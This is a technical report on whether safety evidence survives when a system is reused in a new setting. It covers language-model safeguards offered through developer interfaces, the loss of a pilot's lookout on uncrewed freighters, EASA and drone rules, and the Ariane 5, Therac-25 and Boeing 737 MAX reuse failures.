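Testers and model developers had a similar argument in 2024. Testers who had used developer interfaces reported, in an article carried by the Las Vegas Sun, that experts rated half of the models' election answers inaccurate. Meta's Llama 2 had said that Californians could vote by text message. A Meta spokesperson replied that Llama 2 was a model for developers and that the public would not use it to ask about elections. But developers use such models to build products for the public, so this reply leaves those developers responsible for adding whatever protection the model lacks.

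Whether a safeguard survives reuse depends largely on where it runs.

| Safeguard | Developer's own app | Customer's product, through the developer interface | Weights on the customer's own computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training to refuse harmful requests | Present | Present, but new instructions and tools may weaken it | Present, but the customer can train it away |
| Filter or monitor on the developer's servers | Present if switched on | Present only if the developer applies it to this route | Absent |
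| Web search and links to official sources | Present if built into the app | Present only if the customer adds or enables them | Present only if the customer adds them |

Even the developer can be mistaken about which safeguards are working. According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its use of a classifier, a program that screens for dangerous content, and then revised one of its past ratings for chemical and biological risk. The pharmacy company could guard against a similar gap by sending its finished product harmless test requests that should trigger the filter, and repeating them after each update.

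## How much of the safety came from people: crewed and uncrewed aircraft

Part of the airliner's safety record is due to its pilot, and the freighter has no pilot. A company that uses a language model through a developer interface may instead lose some software safeguards.

### What the pilot adds

Call an encounter a conflict if the two aircraft will come dangerously close unless someone acts. Let *m* be the share of conflicts that the network misses, and *c* the share of those misses that the pilot catches in time. Then

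share of conflicts that nobody catches = *m* × (1 − *c*).

With invented figures, a network that misses 1 conflict in 1,000 and a pilot who catches 95 per cent of the misses leave

0.001 × 0.05 = 0.00005, or 1 in 20,000.

Without the pilot, the figure is 1 in 1,000, twenty times worse. The factor is 1 / (1 − *c*), so it depends only on *c*, the share of misses the pilot catches. Removing a pilot who catches 99 per cent of misses makes the result a hundred times worse, and removing one who catches half makes it twice as bad. A company that doesn't know whether its pilots catch 95 or 99 per cent therefore can't know how much better the network must become to replace them.

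Companies are also more likely to know how well pilots spot aircraft in general than how well they spot the ones the network misses. These two rates can differ a lot, because haze that hides an aircraft from a camera also hides it from a person. Suppose a tenth of conflicts happen in haze, and pilots spot 98 per cent of aircraft in clear air but only 68 per cent in haze. Their overall rate would still be 95 per cent.

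| Conditions | Conflicts | Missed by the network | Share of misses the pilot also fails to catch | Caught by nobody |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear air | 900,000 | 100 | 2% | 2 |
| Haze | 100,000 | 900 | 32% | 288 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 29% | 290 |

Multiplying the two averages predicts 50 uncaught conflicts in a million for the airliner, but the true number is 290. The freighter, which has no pilot, would have 1,000 in the same weather. Removing the pilot would therefore multiply uncaught conflicts by 3.4, not by 20 as the averages imply. The freighter's risk is the same in both calculations, and the ratio is smaller only because the airliner was less safe than its engineers thought.

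The freighter may also fly in different weather from the airliner. If 30 per cent of its conflicts happen in haze, the network misses about 2,780 in a million and nobody catches any of them, which is almost ten times the airliner's figure.

### A supervisor at the end of a data link

The freighter does have some human backup, because a supervisor on the ground watches it over a data link. Suppose that the link works 98 per cent of the time and that a supervisor who is watching the right screen catches 80 per cent of the network's misses. With one aircraft to watch, the supervisor catches

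0.98 × 0.80 = 78.4%

of them, leaving 216 uncaught conflicts in a million. With four aircraft, and a quarter of the supervisor's attention for each, the share falls to

0.98 × 0.25 × 0.80 = 19.6%,

which leaves 804. Raising the link's reliability to 99.9 per cent would only reduce that to 800. Engineers can measure a data link much more easily than attention, but in this example attention matters far more.

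An alarm that directs the supervisor to the right screen would help, but it would need another detector, because the network can't raise an alarm about an aircraft it has missed. The link may also fail when the supervisor needs it most, for instance in a storm that also hides traffic from the camera. The two failures would then occur together, as they did in the haze.

### Some failures become less serious

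Some of the network's errors matter less when nobody is aboard. If a false alert makes an airliner swerve, passengers not wearing seat belts may break bones, but a similar swerve on the freighter might only damage cargo. Someone reassessing the network could reasonably give false alerts a lower severity class on the freighter, provided the swerve does not take it towards other traffic or over a town.

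Failing to detect another aircraft can still kill people in that aircraft or on the ground. The design assurance level can therefore be higher or lower than the airliner's level C, depending on the use. These classifications are plausible, but an authority might disagree with them.

| Use of the network | Likely result of a miss | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts an airliner's pilot, who is also looking out | Less time to avoid the other aircraft | C |
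| Steers a freighter by itself in shared airspace | Collision with an aircraft carrying people | A |
| Gives extra warnings to the supervisor of a freighter whose separate avoidance system is good enough alone | The supervisor learns of traffic later | D |
| Steers a freighter in airspace closed to other traffic, over empty land | Little, if the airspace really is closed | D |

A learned network could not currently get approval for the use that needs level A. In Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning, published in 2024, EASA said it would initially accept networks trained on labelled examples only if they needed level C or lower. Until it has more experience with machine learning, EASA also rules out the usual credit for independent components, so the freighter company can add a second detector for safety but cannot use it to lower the network's own level. The company's realistic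 options are the last two rows, where the network does a less important job or flies somewhere less dangerous.

### EASA's levels of human involvement

EASA also classifies AI systems by what they leave for people to do, using levels that are separate from the design assurance levels. Level 0 comes from a conference paper by EASA (2026), and the other levels are also in Issue 02.

| AI level | What the AI does | What the person does |
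|---|---|---|
| 0 | Collects and analyses information in the background, with no link to a decision | Does not interact with it directly |
| 1A | Adds to what the person can perceive | Makes every decision and carries it out |
| 1B | Helps the person choose a decision or action | Makes every decision and carries it out |
| 2A | Cooperates: can select and carry out actions to help with the person's goal | Oversees everything and can override it |
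| 2B | Collaborates: works with the person towards a shared goal | Oversees everything and can override it |
| 3A | Has full authority to decide and act | Monitors from a distance and can step in |
| 3B | Has full authority to decide and act | Nothing |

The network is at Level 1 on the airliner and Level 3A on the freighter. The network on the freighter would be at Level 2 instead if the company could show that its supervisor really oversees every action. The company has a reason to argue for this, because EASA's first proposed rules, NPA 2025-07, do not go beyond Level 2. But EASA warns that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough, and suggests that authorities ask whether the expected human role is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations. That role is probably unrealistic for a supervisor who splits their attention equally among four aircraft.

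Moving from Level 1 to Level 2 means showing that the person can follow what the system is doing and take over. *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, a summary by the drone-training site 120magl, lists the proposal's requirements for people: explanations they can use during operation, a shared picture of the situation, and ways to reallocate tasks and manage errors. The proposal leaves out systems whose failure could be catastrophic, so it would exclude the freighter's network even if the company won the argument about Level 2.

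In June, EASA (2026) released a proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, which extends the guidance to Level 3, where the person may be remote or absent. According to mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), Issue 03 describes two substitutes for having a person present. Under remote oversight, a person steps in when the system raises an alert. Under delegated oversight, an independent system does the monitoring instead of a human.

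Remote oversight would do little about missed aircraft, because a network that has missed one raises no alert. Delegated oversight could work, but only if the second system does not fail in the same conditions. A second camera would have much the same trouble with haze, while a radar would probably have less.

Issue 03 would also let an AI system that makes operations safer overall meet a design assurance level one step lower, except, according to mefby, for the most catastrophic failures. If the airliner's network qualified because it gave pilots useful extra warnings, that benefit would be specific to the airliner. The freighter company would need to notice that the developer had built the network to a lower level because of that benefit.

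EASA uses a similar principle for AI tools in aviation organisations. A tool should go through qualification, a formal demonstration that it is fit for the job, if people rely on its output unchecked in safety-related work. EASA may not require qualification if people fully and independently check the output. A tool can therefore need more evidence simply because an organisation has stopped checking its output.

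None of this is settled. Comments on NPA 2025-07 closed in March 2026, and EASA had not yet published its responses in September, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026). A second proposal will apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation. The industry standard for machine learning, ED-324 / ARP6983, has also missed its June 2026 target. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page lists it as a draft due on 31 December 2026, with supporting information and use cases to follow in mid-2027.

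### What EASA asks about reused models

Issue 02 has a section on reusing trained models. Before building one into a new system, the applicant has to assess whether its intended behaviour, operational design domain and performance suit the new use. The applicant also checks the documentation, any legal restrictions and the development level the new use requires.

For models that are already approved, EASA distinguishes a *change of installation* from a *change of application*. Moving a function from one airport to another is a change of installation. EASA's example of a change of application, which is close to this report's own, is taking a network that detects only aircraft in a traffic-avoidance system and using it to detect drones.

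A table then shows which objectives the applicant must meet again. After a change of installation, 12 of its 50 rows can keep their credit. These mostly cover the original requirements, the model's architecture and the plan for training it. After a change of application, no row keeps its credit automatically. The freighter's network still detects aircraft, so the company could call the move a change of installation. An authority could reply that steering an aircraft is a different function from alerting a pilot, which would make the move a change of application, and the 12 rows would no longer keep their credit automatically.

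Neither category directly covers the loss of the pilot. That loss is considered in the safety assessment, which may require a higher design assurance level. If so, EASA lets the company keep old records that satisfy the new level and create some of the missing ones by working backwards from the finished product. This helps much more with conventional software than with a neural network, whose weights follow no written requirements.

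EASA, like the FAA, wants buyers of ready-made models to deactivate the functions they will not use. A company that buys a general-purpose model to summarise maintenance reports can block other requests, but it cannot switch off the model's ability to write poetry, because no separate part of the model does that. According to mefby, Issue 03 would allow off-the-shelf models, including large language models, only under strict limits on how critical their use may be.

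### Drone rules that assess the flight

Drone regulators have dealt with aircraft without a pilot on board for longer, and they often start by assessing the operation instead of the aircraft. Their main method is the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), from JARUS, an international group of aviation authorities. In Europe, an operator uses it to prepare a safety case for its planned flights, and the national authority decides whether to authorise them.

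SORA grades the danger to people on the ground by the drone's size, its speed and how many people live below. It grades the danger to other aircraft by the airspace the drone flies in. The two grades together give a level from I to VI, which sets how much evidence the operator must provide about its aircraft, crew and procedures.

Take a cargo drone up to eight metres across that flies at up to 75 metres per second in fairly quiet airspace. Before any credit for measures such as a parachute, version 2.5 of SORA treats it like this:

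| People per square kilometre below | Ground risk class | Overall level |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 5 | 4 | III |
| Fewer than 500 | 6 | V |
| Fewer than 50,000 | 8 | Too high for SORA; the operation needs full certification |

The drone is the same in every row. Its operator can lower the requirements by choosing an emptier route, as the freighter company could by flying over the sea.

SORA also specifies what must replace a pilot's lookout. If the remote pilot can see the drone and the sky around it, SORA counts watching for traffic as a protection. An operator flying the drone out of sight needs another way to detect and avoid aircraft. In the riskiest airspace, that method must prevent at least nine in ten of the near-collisions that would otherwise happen. A network's accuracy on images contributes only to detection, while the nine-in-ten figure covers the whole sequence from detection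 to manoeuvre, including any delay while a command travels to the drone.

An operator can use the method to work out how good the evidence about a network needs to be for a particular flight, but not to judge whether old evidence is good. A large freighter over populated land would soon fall outside the method's scope and need the kind of certification that airliners get.

### One collision-avoidance method, two systems

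Aviation has already moved a collision-avoidance system from crewed to uncrewed aircraft. Many airliners carry TCAS II, which tells pilots to climb or descend to avoid a collision. ACAS Xa is its intended replacement, and ACAS Xu is the version for uncrewed aircraft.

Both make decisions the same way, as Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) explain in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*. Engineers describe how two aircraft may move and how bad each outcome would be. A computer then scores every possible instruction for every situation in advance. In flight, the system looks up the current situation about once a second and issues the instruction with the highest score.

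The engineers kept that method and rebuilt much of the system around it. ACAS Xa gives only vertical instructions, while ACAS Xu can also order a turn, which helps aircraft that can't climb fast enough to avoid a collision. Because there is no pilot on board to look for aircraft without transponders, ACAS Xu can take information from sensors such as an onboard radar. The aircraft can also carry out the system's instructions automatically. Each system has its own standard, published in 2018 for Xa and 2020 for Xu. Christensen and colleagues estimate that the full set of situations is roughly nine times larger for Xu.

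This is a good precedent for reusing a method but a poor one for reusing a finished model. Pilot response time is an input to the calculation, so engineers can change it and compute new scores. The freighter company has no such input to change because it has only the finished weights, which correspond to the finished table of scores.

The tables are too large for the computers on current aircraft, so Christensen and colleagues trained small neural networks to reproduce simplified versions of them. The networks gave the correct turn instruction in 99.65 per cent of situations and the correct climb or descent instruction in 97.77 per cent. A short list stored the correct instruction for every situation the networks got wrong, so the combined system matched the original table in every situation the table lists.

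For that setting, this is stronger evidence than any test on a sample of images. But it shows only that the system agrees with the table, and someone moving the system also needs the table to be right for the new setting. The simplified version for turns assumes that both aircraft fly at 200 feet per second, or about 118 knots, while the full standard goes up to 600 knots. The planned use also assumes that all aircraft broadcast their positions and that a pilot checks whether an instruction is safe before following it. On an uncrewed aircraft, every answer would still match the table, but nobody would check whether it was safe to follow.

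The records available to a new user might not mention the pilot. Christensen and colleagues mention two earlier descriptions of the system's operating conditions. One lists only the network's inputs, such as distance and speed. The other includes the weather and the pilot's reaction time. They treat the two as equivalent, which is reasonable for checking a network against a table. When the system is reused, the second is much more useful because it records a condition that the new aircraft does not meet.

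### Was the pilot ever a good backup?

The earlier calculation assumed that the pilot catches 95 per cent of the network's misses, which may be far too high. The FAA's guidance to pilots allows 12.5 seconds to see another aircraft, recognise the danger, decide what to do and change course. Two aircraft flying head-on at 120 metres per second each close three kilometres in that time, so the pilot would have to spot the other aircraft from at least that far away, when it looks very small from the front.

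Flight trials at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory in the 1970s and 1980s measured how often pilots of light aircraft saw another aircraft approaching. Without an alert, they saw it in 36 of 64 encounters (56 per cent), typically about 1.8 kilometres away. With an alert that told them where to look, they saw it in 57 of 66 (86 per cent). The lower figure applies here because a pilot gets no alert about an aircraft the network has missed.

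If the pilot catches 56 per cent of misses, the airliner is left with 440 uncaught conflicts in a million, and removing the pilot multiplies that number by only 2.3. Even 56 per cent may be too high, since some of the sightings in the trials may have come too late to help.

People also don't reliably follow good alerts. In 2007, Kuchar and Drumm of the same laboratory reported how airline pilots near Boston had responded to TCAS instructions to climb. Only 13 per cent responded as quickly and firmly as the system's designers had assumed. Another 63 per cent moved in the right direction but too slowly or too gently, and 24 per cent moved in the opposite direction. Some may have had good reasons, such as seeing the other aircraft. Still, an uncrewed aircraft that follows instructions automatically might do better at this step. Engineers who assume that pilots will respond promptly can make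 a dangerous mistake even in systems without machine learning, as they did with the Boeing 737 MAX.

Reliable automation can make people worse at monitoring it. In a laboratory experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), people had to notice failures in an automated system while they did other tasks. They caught 82 per cent when the system's reliability varied and 33 per cent when it was constant. The participants weren't airline pilots, so the numbers may not apply to a cockpit, but the effect would undermine a simple sum. If a developer halves the network's misses from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000, and pilots relax enough to catch 90 per cent instead of 95, then

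0.0005 × 0.10 = 0.00005,

and the airliner is exactly as safe as before.

The critics of human backup are right, then, that removing a person may reduce safety less than it seems, but the freighter could still be unsafe. If pilots catch few misses, the network may already have needed a higher design assurance level on the airliner, where the hazard analysis gave credit for a pilot looking out. Reassessing the network for the freighter could therefore uncover a mistake in the first approval. The critics also rely on trials of failures that researchers chose in advance, and one reason to keep a pilot is to handle failures nobody anticipated.

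### Cars without drivers

Car companies have also tested automated cars on public roads with a person ready to take over, and then removed that person. The record from the first stage reflects the safety of the car and driver together, just as an airliner's record reflects that of the aircraft and pilot. Unlike airlines, car companies can log every takeover and simulate what the car would have done without it.

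The driver's weakness as a backup became clear in March 2018, when an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. US accident investigators found that the software had detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact but did not recognize what it was detecting. Uber had turned off the car's own emergency braking while the software was driving and relied on the operator, who was looking at a phone. Uber had earlier cut the crew of each test car from two people to one.

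Attentive drivers can also be slow. Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 people in a simulator to take back control at motorway speed when there was no emergency, and they took between about 2 and 26 seconds. A car at 70 miles per hour covers some 800 metres in 26 seconds. Drivers respond faster when they can see danger, so these times overstate how long they would take in an emergency. But the times also show that people vary widely, so an average would hide the slow drivers, who matter most for safety.

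Removing the driver from a car can work. Waymo's researchers compared 56.7 million miles without a driver, up to January 2025, with estimates for human drivers in the same areas, and found 85 per cent fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries. Besides removing the driver, Waymo limited where its cars could go, fitted them with several kinds of sensor and had staff on call to give them guidance. The comparison is with ordinary human driving, so it does not measure how much the test drivers had contributed to safety when they supervised the cars.

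Drivers also contribute to safety after a collision. In San Francisco in October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw the person into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked but could not avoid hitting the pedestrian, then tried to pull over and dragged the person about six metres. A human driver would probably have stopped and looked after hitting someone. A company that measured its test drivers only by the collisions they prevented would miss this contribution.

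## Whether the conditions of safe use can be written down: three failures of reused software

The three best-documented failures of software reuse involved the Ariane 5 rocket, the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine and the Boeing 737 MAX. Programmers wrote the software line by line rather than training a model, so in principle they could have listed everything each program needed from its surroundings. In all three cases, engineers moved a function into a new product without carrying over the safety work.

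The accidents test the view that safety evidence carries over under stated conditions, and they test it on ordinary code, which is a fairly easy case. If engineers could not state and check the conditions for ordinary code, they will find it harder to do so for a neural network.

### Ariane 5: a number that grew too large

On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds into its flight sequence. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the failure to a unit that measured the rocket's orientation and movement. The main computer used those measurements to steer the engine nozzles. The unit's design, and especially its software, came almost unchanged from Ariane 4.

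Before launch, part of the unit's software aligned it by working out which way was down and which way was north. The calculation only works while the rocket is standing still, so it has no use after lift-off. On Ariane 4 it still ran for about 40 seconds of flight so that, if the countdown stopped in its last few seconds, the launch team could restart quickly instead of repeating an alignment that took at least 45 minutes. The feature was useful once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and did not need it, but the engineers kept it so that both rockets would have the same software.

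The alignment software calculated a number called the horizontal bias, which depended on the rocket's horizontal speed. It then converted this number from a 64-bit format to a 16-bit whole number, which cannot be larger than

2¹⁵ − 1 = 32,767.

The reused software converted a value called the horizontal bias to a 16-bit signed integer, which can't exceed 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed five times as fast as Ariane 4. Suppose, with invented figures, that the bias never went above 10,000 on Ariane 4. If it rose in proportion to speed, it would reach 50,000 on Ariane 5, which is too large to convert.

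About 37 seconds after the command to ignite the main engine, and about ten seconds before the alignment software would have stopped by itself, the number became too large and the conversion failed. The unit's computer then shut down, as its specification required after any software error, and sent out a diagnostic code. The main computer treated the code as flight data and swung the nozzles as far as they would go to correct a deviation that had not happened. The rocket turned more than 20 degrees away from its direction of travel, and the air tore it apart.

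Engineers had anticipated this type of error, examined every such operation in the software, and found seven variables that could cause it. Checking all seven would have used more computing time, and they wanted to keep the computer's workload below 80 per cent, so they protected only four. They left the other three, including the horizontal bias, unprotected because they believed that these were physically limited or had a large safety margin, which was correct for Ariane 4's trajectory.

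The rocket carried a backup unit, but the backup had the same hardware and software and had failed for the same reason a fraction of a second earlier. Two copies of the aircraft-spotting network given the same image would likewise miss the same aircraft.

The failed assumption was that the horizontal bias would stay small while the alignment software ran. The companies involved knew about this assumption because they had decided together which variables to protect. But the source code did not explain the decision, and the Inquiry Board found that the volume of documents had hidden it from outside reviewers. The unit's specification did not mention the limit either. The companies had also agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the unit's requirements, so the supplier had no new figures to compare with the old limit.

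A realistic test would have revealed the problem. The engineers had planned to include the real units in simulations of the whole flight but dropped the idea in 1992, partly because they considered the units already fully qualified. After the accident, investigators ran the software with the actual trajectory and reproduced the failure.

A procedure for reuse could also have caught the problem. The FAA's later circular on reusable components, for example, covers both out-of-range inputs and unneeded functions. Testing the inputs would have required somebody to supply the trajectory. Switching off the unneeded alignment software at lift-off, the Board's first recommendation, would have saved the rocket even if nobody had looked at the trajectory.

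### Would a contract in the code have saved the rocket?

Jézéquel and Meyer (1997), in *Design by Contract*, blamed the loss on a "reuse specification error". In the method they recommend, programmers attach a *contract* to each piece of code, stating what the code requires of its inputs and what it guarantees in return. Eiffel, a programming language that Meyer created, has contracts built in. For the failed conversion, they proposed the requirement

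horizontal_bias ≤ Maximum_bias.

Jézéquel and Meyer wrote that such contracts would "probably" have prevented the crash. Their main reason was that a competent review team would have checked every contract before reusing the code, and would have seen that Ariane 5 broke this one. Automatic checks during testing might also have found the error. Jézéquel and Meyer accepted that the unit probably had too little computing power for checks in flight. In-flight checks might not have helped anyway, because a failed check would also have been a software error and could have shut the unit down.

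Garlington (1997), in *Critique of "Put it in the contract"*, disagreed. Garlington, who wrote flight-control software at Lockheed Martin, pointed out that the contract could have worked through review only if all of these things had happened:

1. A programmer wrote down the limit, although the team thought nobody would ever exceed it.
2. The programmer wrote it correctly.
3. Someone who understood the whole rocket read the code.
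4. That person examined this contract carefully, among a great many others.
5. That person had the Ariane 5 trajectory.

Even if each of the five steps had an 80 per cent chance of success, independently of the others, the whole chain would succeed about 33 per cent of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). The 80 per cent figure is invented, but the calculation shows that a chain can be unlikely to succeed even when each step is likely to.

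The second step is harder than it looks, as the mistakes in Jézéquel and Meyer's own example show. The example checked a whole number, but the conversion that failed started from a floating-point number, so the error would have happened before the check. It also set no lower limit, although a large negative number would have caused the same failure.

Garlington's first step seems less doubtful than the others. The engineers had already analysed the conversion and decided not to protect it, so they might well have recorded the limit if their method had required it. The fifth step is the most serious problem because the companies had deliberately left out the trajectory. Automatic checks during the tests they ran would therefore probably have found nothing. Garlington thought an integrated test with the right trajectory would have caught the error without contracts.

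In a later reply, posted alongside comments by the computer scientist Robert Dewar and others, Jézéquel agreed that contracts were neither sufficient nor strictly necessary, but wrote that it was necessary to check a component's specification before reusing it in a new context. This claim is much weaker than the earlier "probably", and it leaves little to dispute. A written limit would have helped the Ariane engineers only if somebody had also been responsible for comparing it with the new rocket's flight path.

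### Therac-25: the fault that used to blow fuses

The Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), gave six patients massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987.

AECL had earlier built two machines with a French company, CGR. The Therac-6 produced only X-rays, while the Therac-20 could produce either X-rays or electrons. Both were older CGR designs with a computer added for convenience. According to Leveson's *Medical Devices*, the hardware could work without the computer, and the companies kept its standard safety devices. These included *interlocks*, which stop a machine from operating when its parts are in the wrong position.

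AECL designed the Therac-25 for computer control from the start. Its programmers adapted software from the Therac-6 and borrowed electron-treatment routines from the Therac-20, according to Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*. AECL's quality assurance manager apparently did not know about the borrowed routines. Leveson (2017), in *The Therac-25*, however, says that much of the software came from the Therac-20. Either way, AECL reused code without many of the hardware protections that had surrounded it and relied on software checks instead.

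Those protections mattered because the two treatments need beams of very different strengths. To make X-rays, the machine fires an electron beam about 100 times as strong as the one for electron treatment, and a metal target and filter stand between the beam and the patient. If the strong beam reaches the patient directly, it can kill them.

In March 1986, an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-rays instead of "e" for electrons, then quickly corrected the mistake. The screen showed that the beam was ready. When the operator started the treatment, the machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54", which the manual did not explain, along with a reading far below the intended dose. The operator pressed a key to continue, as was usual after a pause. The patient should have received 180 rads, but later simulations suggested a dose of 16,500 to 25,000, roughly 90 to 140 times as much, over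 a very small area. He died five months after the treatment. A second patient died after the same sequence of events occurred in April.

The operator was a poor backup through no fault of their own. The dose reading was low because the beam had overwhelmed the sensor. The video monitor in the control area was unplugged, and the intercom was broken. Harmless malfunctions were also so common, with about 40 on some days at another clinic, that operators learned to ignore them.

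The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, worked with the operator to reproduce the error and found that it happened only when someone edited the prescription fast enough. Frank Borger, a physicist in Chicago, then looked for the same error in a Therac-20. He had noticed that the machine blew fuses up to three times a week when new students began using it, then worked normally for months. The students were triggering the fault by editing prescriptions in unusual ways. Separate protective circuits on the Therac-20 kept the beam off, so the only result was a blown fuse.

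The Therac-20's good safety record therefore reflected its software and hardware together, much as an airliner's record reflects both its network and its pilot. The hardware had kept software errors from being more than a nuisance, so nobody had recorded a dangerous one. This is a real example of the "masked failures" that Ladkin warned about.

The Therac-25's own safety record was also misleading. The clinic in Tyler had treated more than 500 patients over two years without a serious accident. During that time the operator became faster at typing, and fast editing triggered the fault, so the machine was probably becoming more dangerous. Its operational profile had changed even though the clinic, the operator and the software were the same.

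AECL had also produced some very reassuring numbers. Its 1983 safety analysis gave a probability of 4 in a billion that the computer would select the wrong mode, but explicitly left out any remaining programming errors. If that figure meant failures per treatment, a company would need

3 / (4 × 10⁻⁹) = 750 million

treatments without a failure to support it with 95 per cent confidence. Leveson writes that the software had worked tens of thousands of times before it overdosed anyone. By the same formula, 30,000 clean treatments would support a limit of only 1 in 10,000.

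After an overdose at another hospital, AECL replied that its machine could not have caused the injury and that there had apparently been no similar cases. It told Hager much the same after the first accident in Tyler, although by then it must have known of others. Each hospital therefore saw its accident as isolated and unexplained.

The failed assumption was that something other than the software would stop a dangerous beam. AECL's engineers knew they had left out hardware protections, but nothing in the surviving records suggests that anyone knew the old code depended on them, and no document listed that dependence as a condition of use. A procedure for listing only known conditions would probably have missed it.

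AECL could have recognized the danger without finding the bug by asking what each of the old protections had prevented and what would prevent it now. It could have answered both questions from the hardware alone. The freighter company could ask the same questions about the airliner's pilot, even if it does not know which aircraft the network misses.

### Boeing 737 MAX: more power and fewer protections

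Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, off Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high, and a flight-control function called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

Boeing had already used a version of MCAS on the KC-46, a US Air Force refuelling tanker based on the 767 airliner. The Air Force told Air Force Magazine that the tanker needed MCAS because its balance shifts as it moves and unloads fuel. The MAX needed it because its larger engines, mounted further forward and higher up, tended to push the nose up further when it was already high.

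In *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure compares the two versions:

| | KC-46 tanker | 737 MAX before the crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors measuring the angle of the nose to the airflow | At least two | One at a time |
| Movement of the stabiliser | Once per activation, with limited power | Repeated, by up to 2.5 degrees each time |
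| How pilots could stop it | Pull back on the stick | Carry out the emergency procedure for a stabiliser that moves by itself |

Boeing told a newspaper that the two systems were not directly comparable, according to aeroTELEGRAPH, which adds that the tanker had a more advanced flight-control computer. Boeing's objection is partly fair, because it reused a function and its name, and nothing in the committee's account shows that it copied the program. But a less advanced computer was a reason to examine more closely what would happen when a sensor failed.

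Boeing also changed MCAS while developing the MAX. In the original design, it worked only at higher speeds, in conditions that airliners rarely meet, and moved the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. Test pilots then found that the aircraft handled poorly close to a stall at lower speeds. In March 2016, a year before certification, Boeing let MCAS work at those speeds too and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. This in effect moved the function to a new setting for a second time, although the aircraft was the same.

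An international team of aviation authorities, quoted by the House Committee, found that nobody had updated the certification plans or the preliminary safety assessment to describe the low-speed version of MCAS. Boeing says it told the FAA about the change many times, and that FAA staff saw the new version in flight tests. But about three hours after managers approved the change, Boeing's chief technical pilot asked an FAA official for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The official did not know about the change and agreed. The committee could not establish whether the chief technical pilot knew about it.

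Boeing's safety case relied on pilots reacting quickly. Its internal documents gave a typical reaction time of about four seconds. In a simulator in 2012, however, one of Boeing's test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS and judged the result "catastrophic". The test took place more than three years before Boeing increased MCAS's power. Boeing recorded the finding in an internal document that it revised several times, but did not tell the FAA, the airlines or their pilots.

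The real crews also had to deal with several alarms at once. The US accident investigator, the NTSB, found in 2019 that the crews' responses did not match the assumptions in Boeing's hazard assessments. It added that FAA guidance let manufacturers make such assumptions without clear direction. Researchers had reported more than a decade earlier that airline pilots near Boston responded slowly to collision warnings, which might have made those assumptions look doubtful.

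In December 2015, a Boeing employee authorised to do certification work for the FAA asked whether a single sensor failure could affect MCAS. Six months later, in answer to a similar question, an employee wrote that MCAS would shut down immediately if the sensor data were faulty. That was wrong, and on the Indonesian flight MCAS activated more than 20 times.

The failed assumption was that pilots would recognise a false activation and correct it within a few seconds. People at Boeing knew what could happen if pilots did not, and had written it down. A careful comparison would have shown that the MAX lacked three of the tanker's protections. A new hazard assessment in 2016 would have meant reconsidering how pilots would react, now that the function was more powerful.

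But a procedure for reused functions helps only if the company treats the function as reused. In 2013, Boeing employees worried that emphasising that MCAS was new could lead to more certification work and training. They agreed to describe it outside the company as an addition to speed trim, an existing 737 function that it was technically part of. The international team thought the FAA should have treated MCAS as novel because it differed from the tanker's version in important ways. The team also thought a special review would probably have found that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator, the surface that pilots use to raise the nose.

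The committee's report comes from the staff of one political party, but much of this account rests on Boeing's own records. After the first crash, an unfinished FAA review found gaps in the information Boeing provided but no failure to comply with the regulations.

The missing conditions could be stated briefly. Boeing's *What does MCAS do?* explains that the redesigned function compares two sensors, activates only once, and never overrides a pilot who is using the control column. CNN (2019) reported that the fix would make MCAS work more like the tanker's version.

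### What a written list could have done

| | Ariane 5 | Therac-25 | 737 MAX |
|---|---|---|---|
| What moved | Alignment software, almost unchanged | Code from two earlier machines | A stabiliser function, in a different form |
| Assumption that failed | The horizontal bias stays below the 16-bit limit | Something besides software stops a dangerous beam | Pilots correct a false activation within seconds |
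| Who knew | The companies that had agreed on it | Apparently nobody, though AECL knew it had left out protections | Some people at Boeing |
| Was it written down? | Yes, but not in the code or the unit's specification | No | Yes, in internal documents |
| What would probably have exposed it | A test with the new trajectory | A hazard analysis that included software errors | A comparison with the tanker and a new hazard assessment in 2016 |

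The conditions of safe use were harder to write down before the accidents than afterwards, when investigators could state each failed condition in one sentence. Before the Ariane launch, the limit on the horizontal bias was one of many assumptions, and the engineers had good reasons to think it harmless. A list of every assumption would have included it, but a reviewer might have spent no more time on it than on any other.

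Better lists would have helped most with Ariane 5, where the condition was an exact number that the engineers knew. With the MAX, the information existed but did not reach the people who needed it, so the remedy is a duty to share it. A list could have helped with the Therac-25 only if it had included the protections around the software as well as the software's requirements. This supports Leveson's argument for a new hazard analysis, because an analyst who starts from possible harm to the patient will ask about a lethal beam even if the programmers haven't mentioned one.

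The aircraft-spotting network has no complete specification, so even the Ariane type of condition is hard to write for it. A broken condition would also be harder to notice. Ariane's software reported an error as soon as the number passed 32,767. But the network will normally still produce an answer for an image outside the range in which it works, and the answer may give no sign that anything is wrong. The Therac-25's dose reading similarly looked plausible but was completely wrong.

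### Successful reuse leaves no inquiry

Governments and companies investigate accidents but rarely investigate reused software that works. Like Leveson's five spacecraft accidents, the three cases therefore cannot show how often reuse fails. They also cannot show how much a new hazard analysis reduces the risk.

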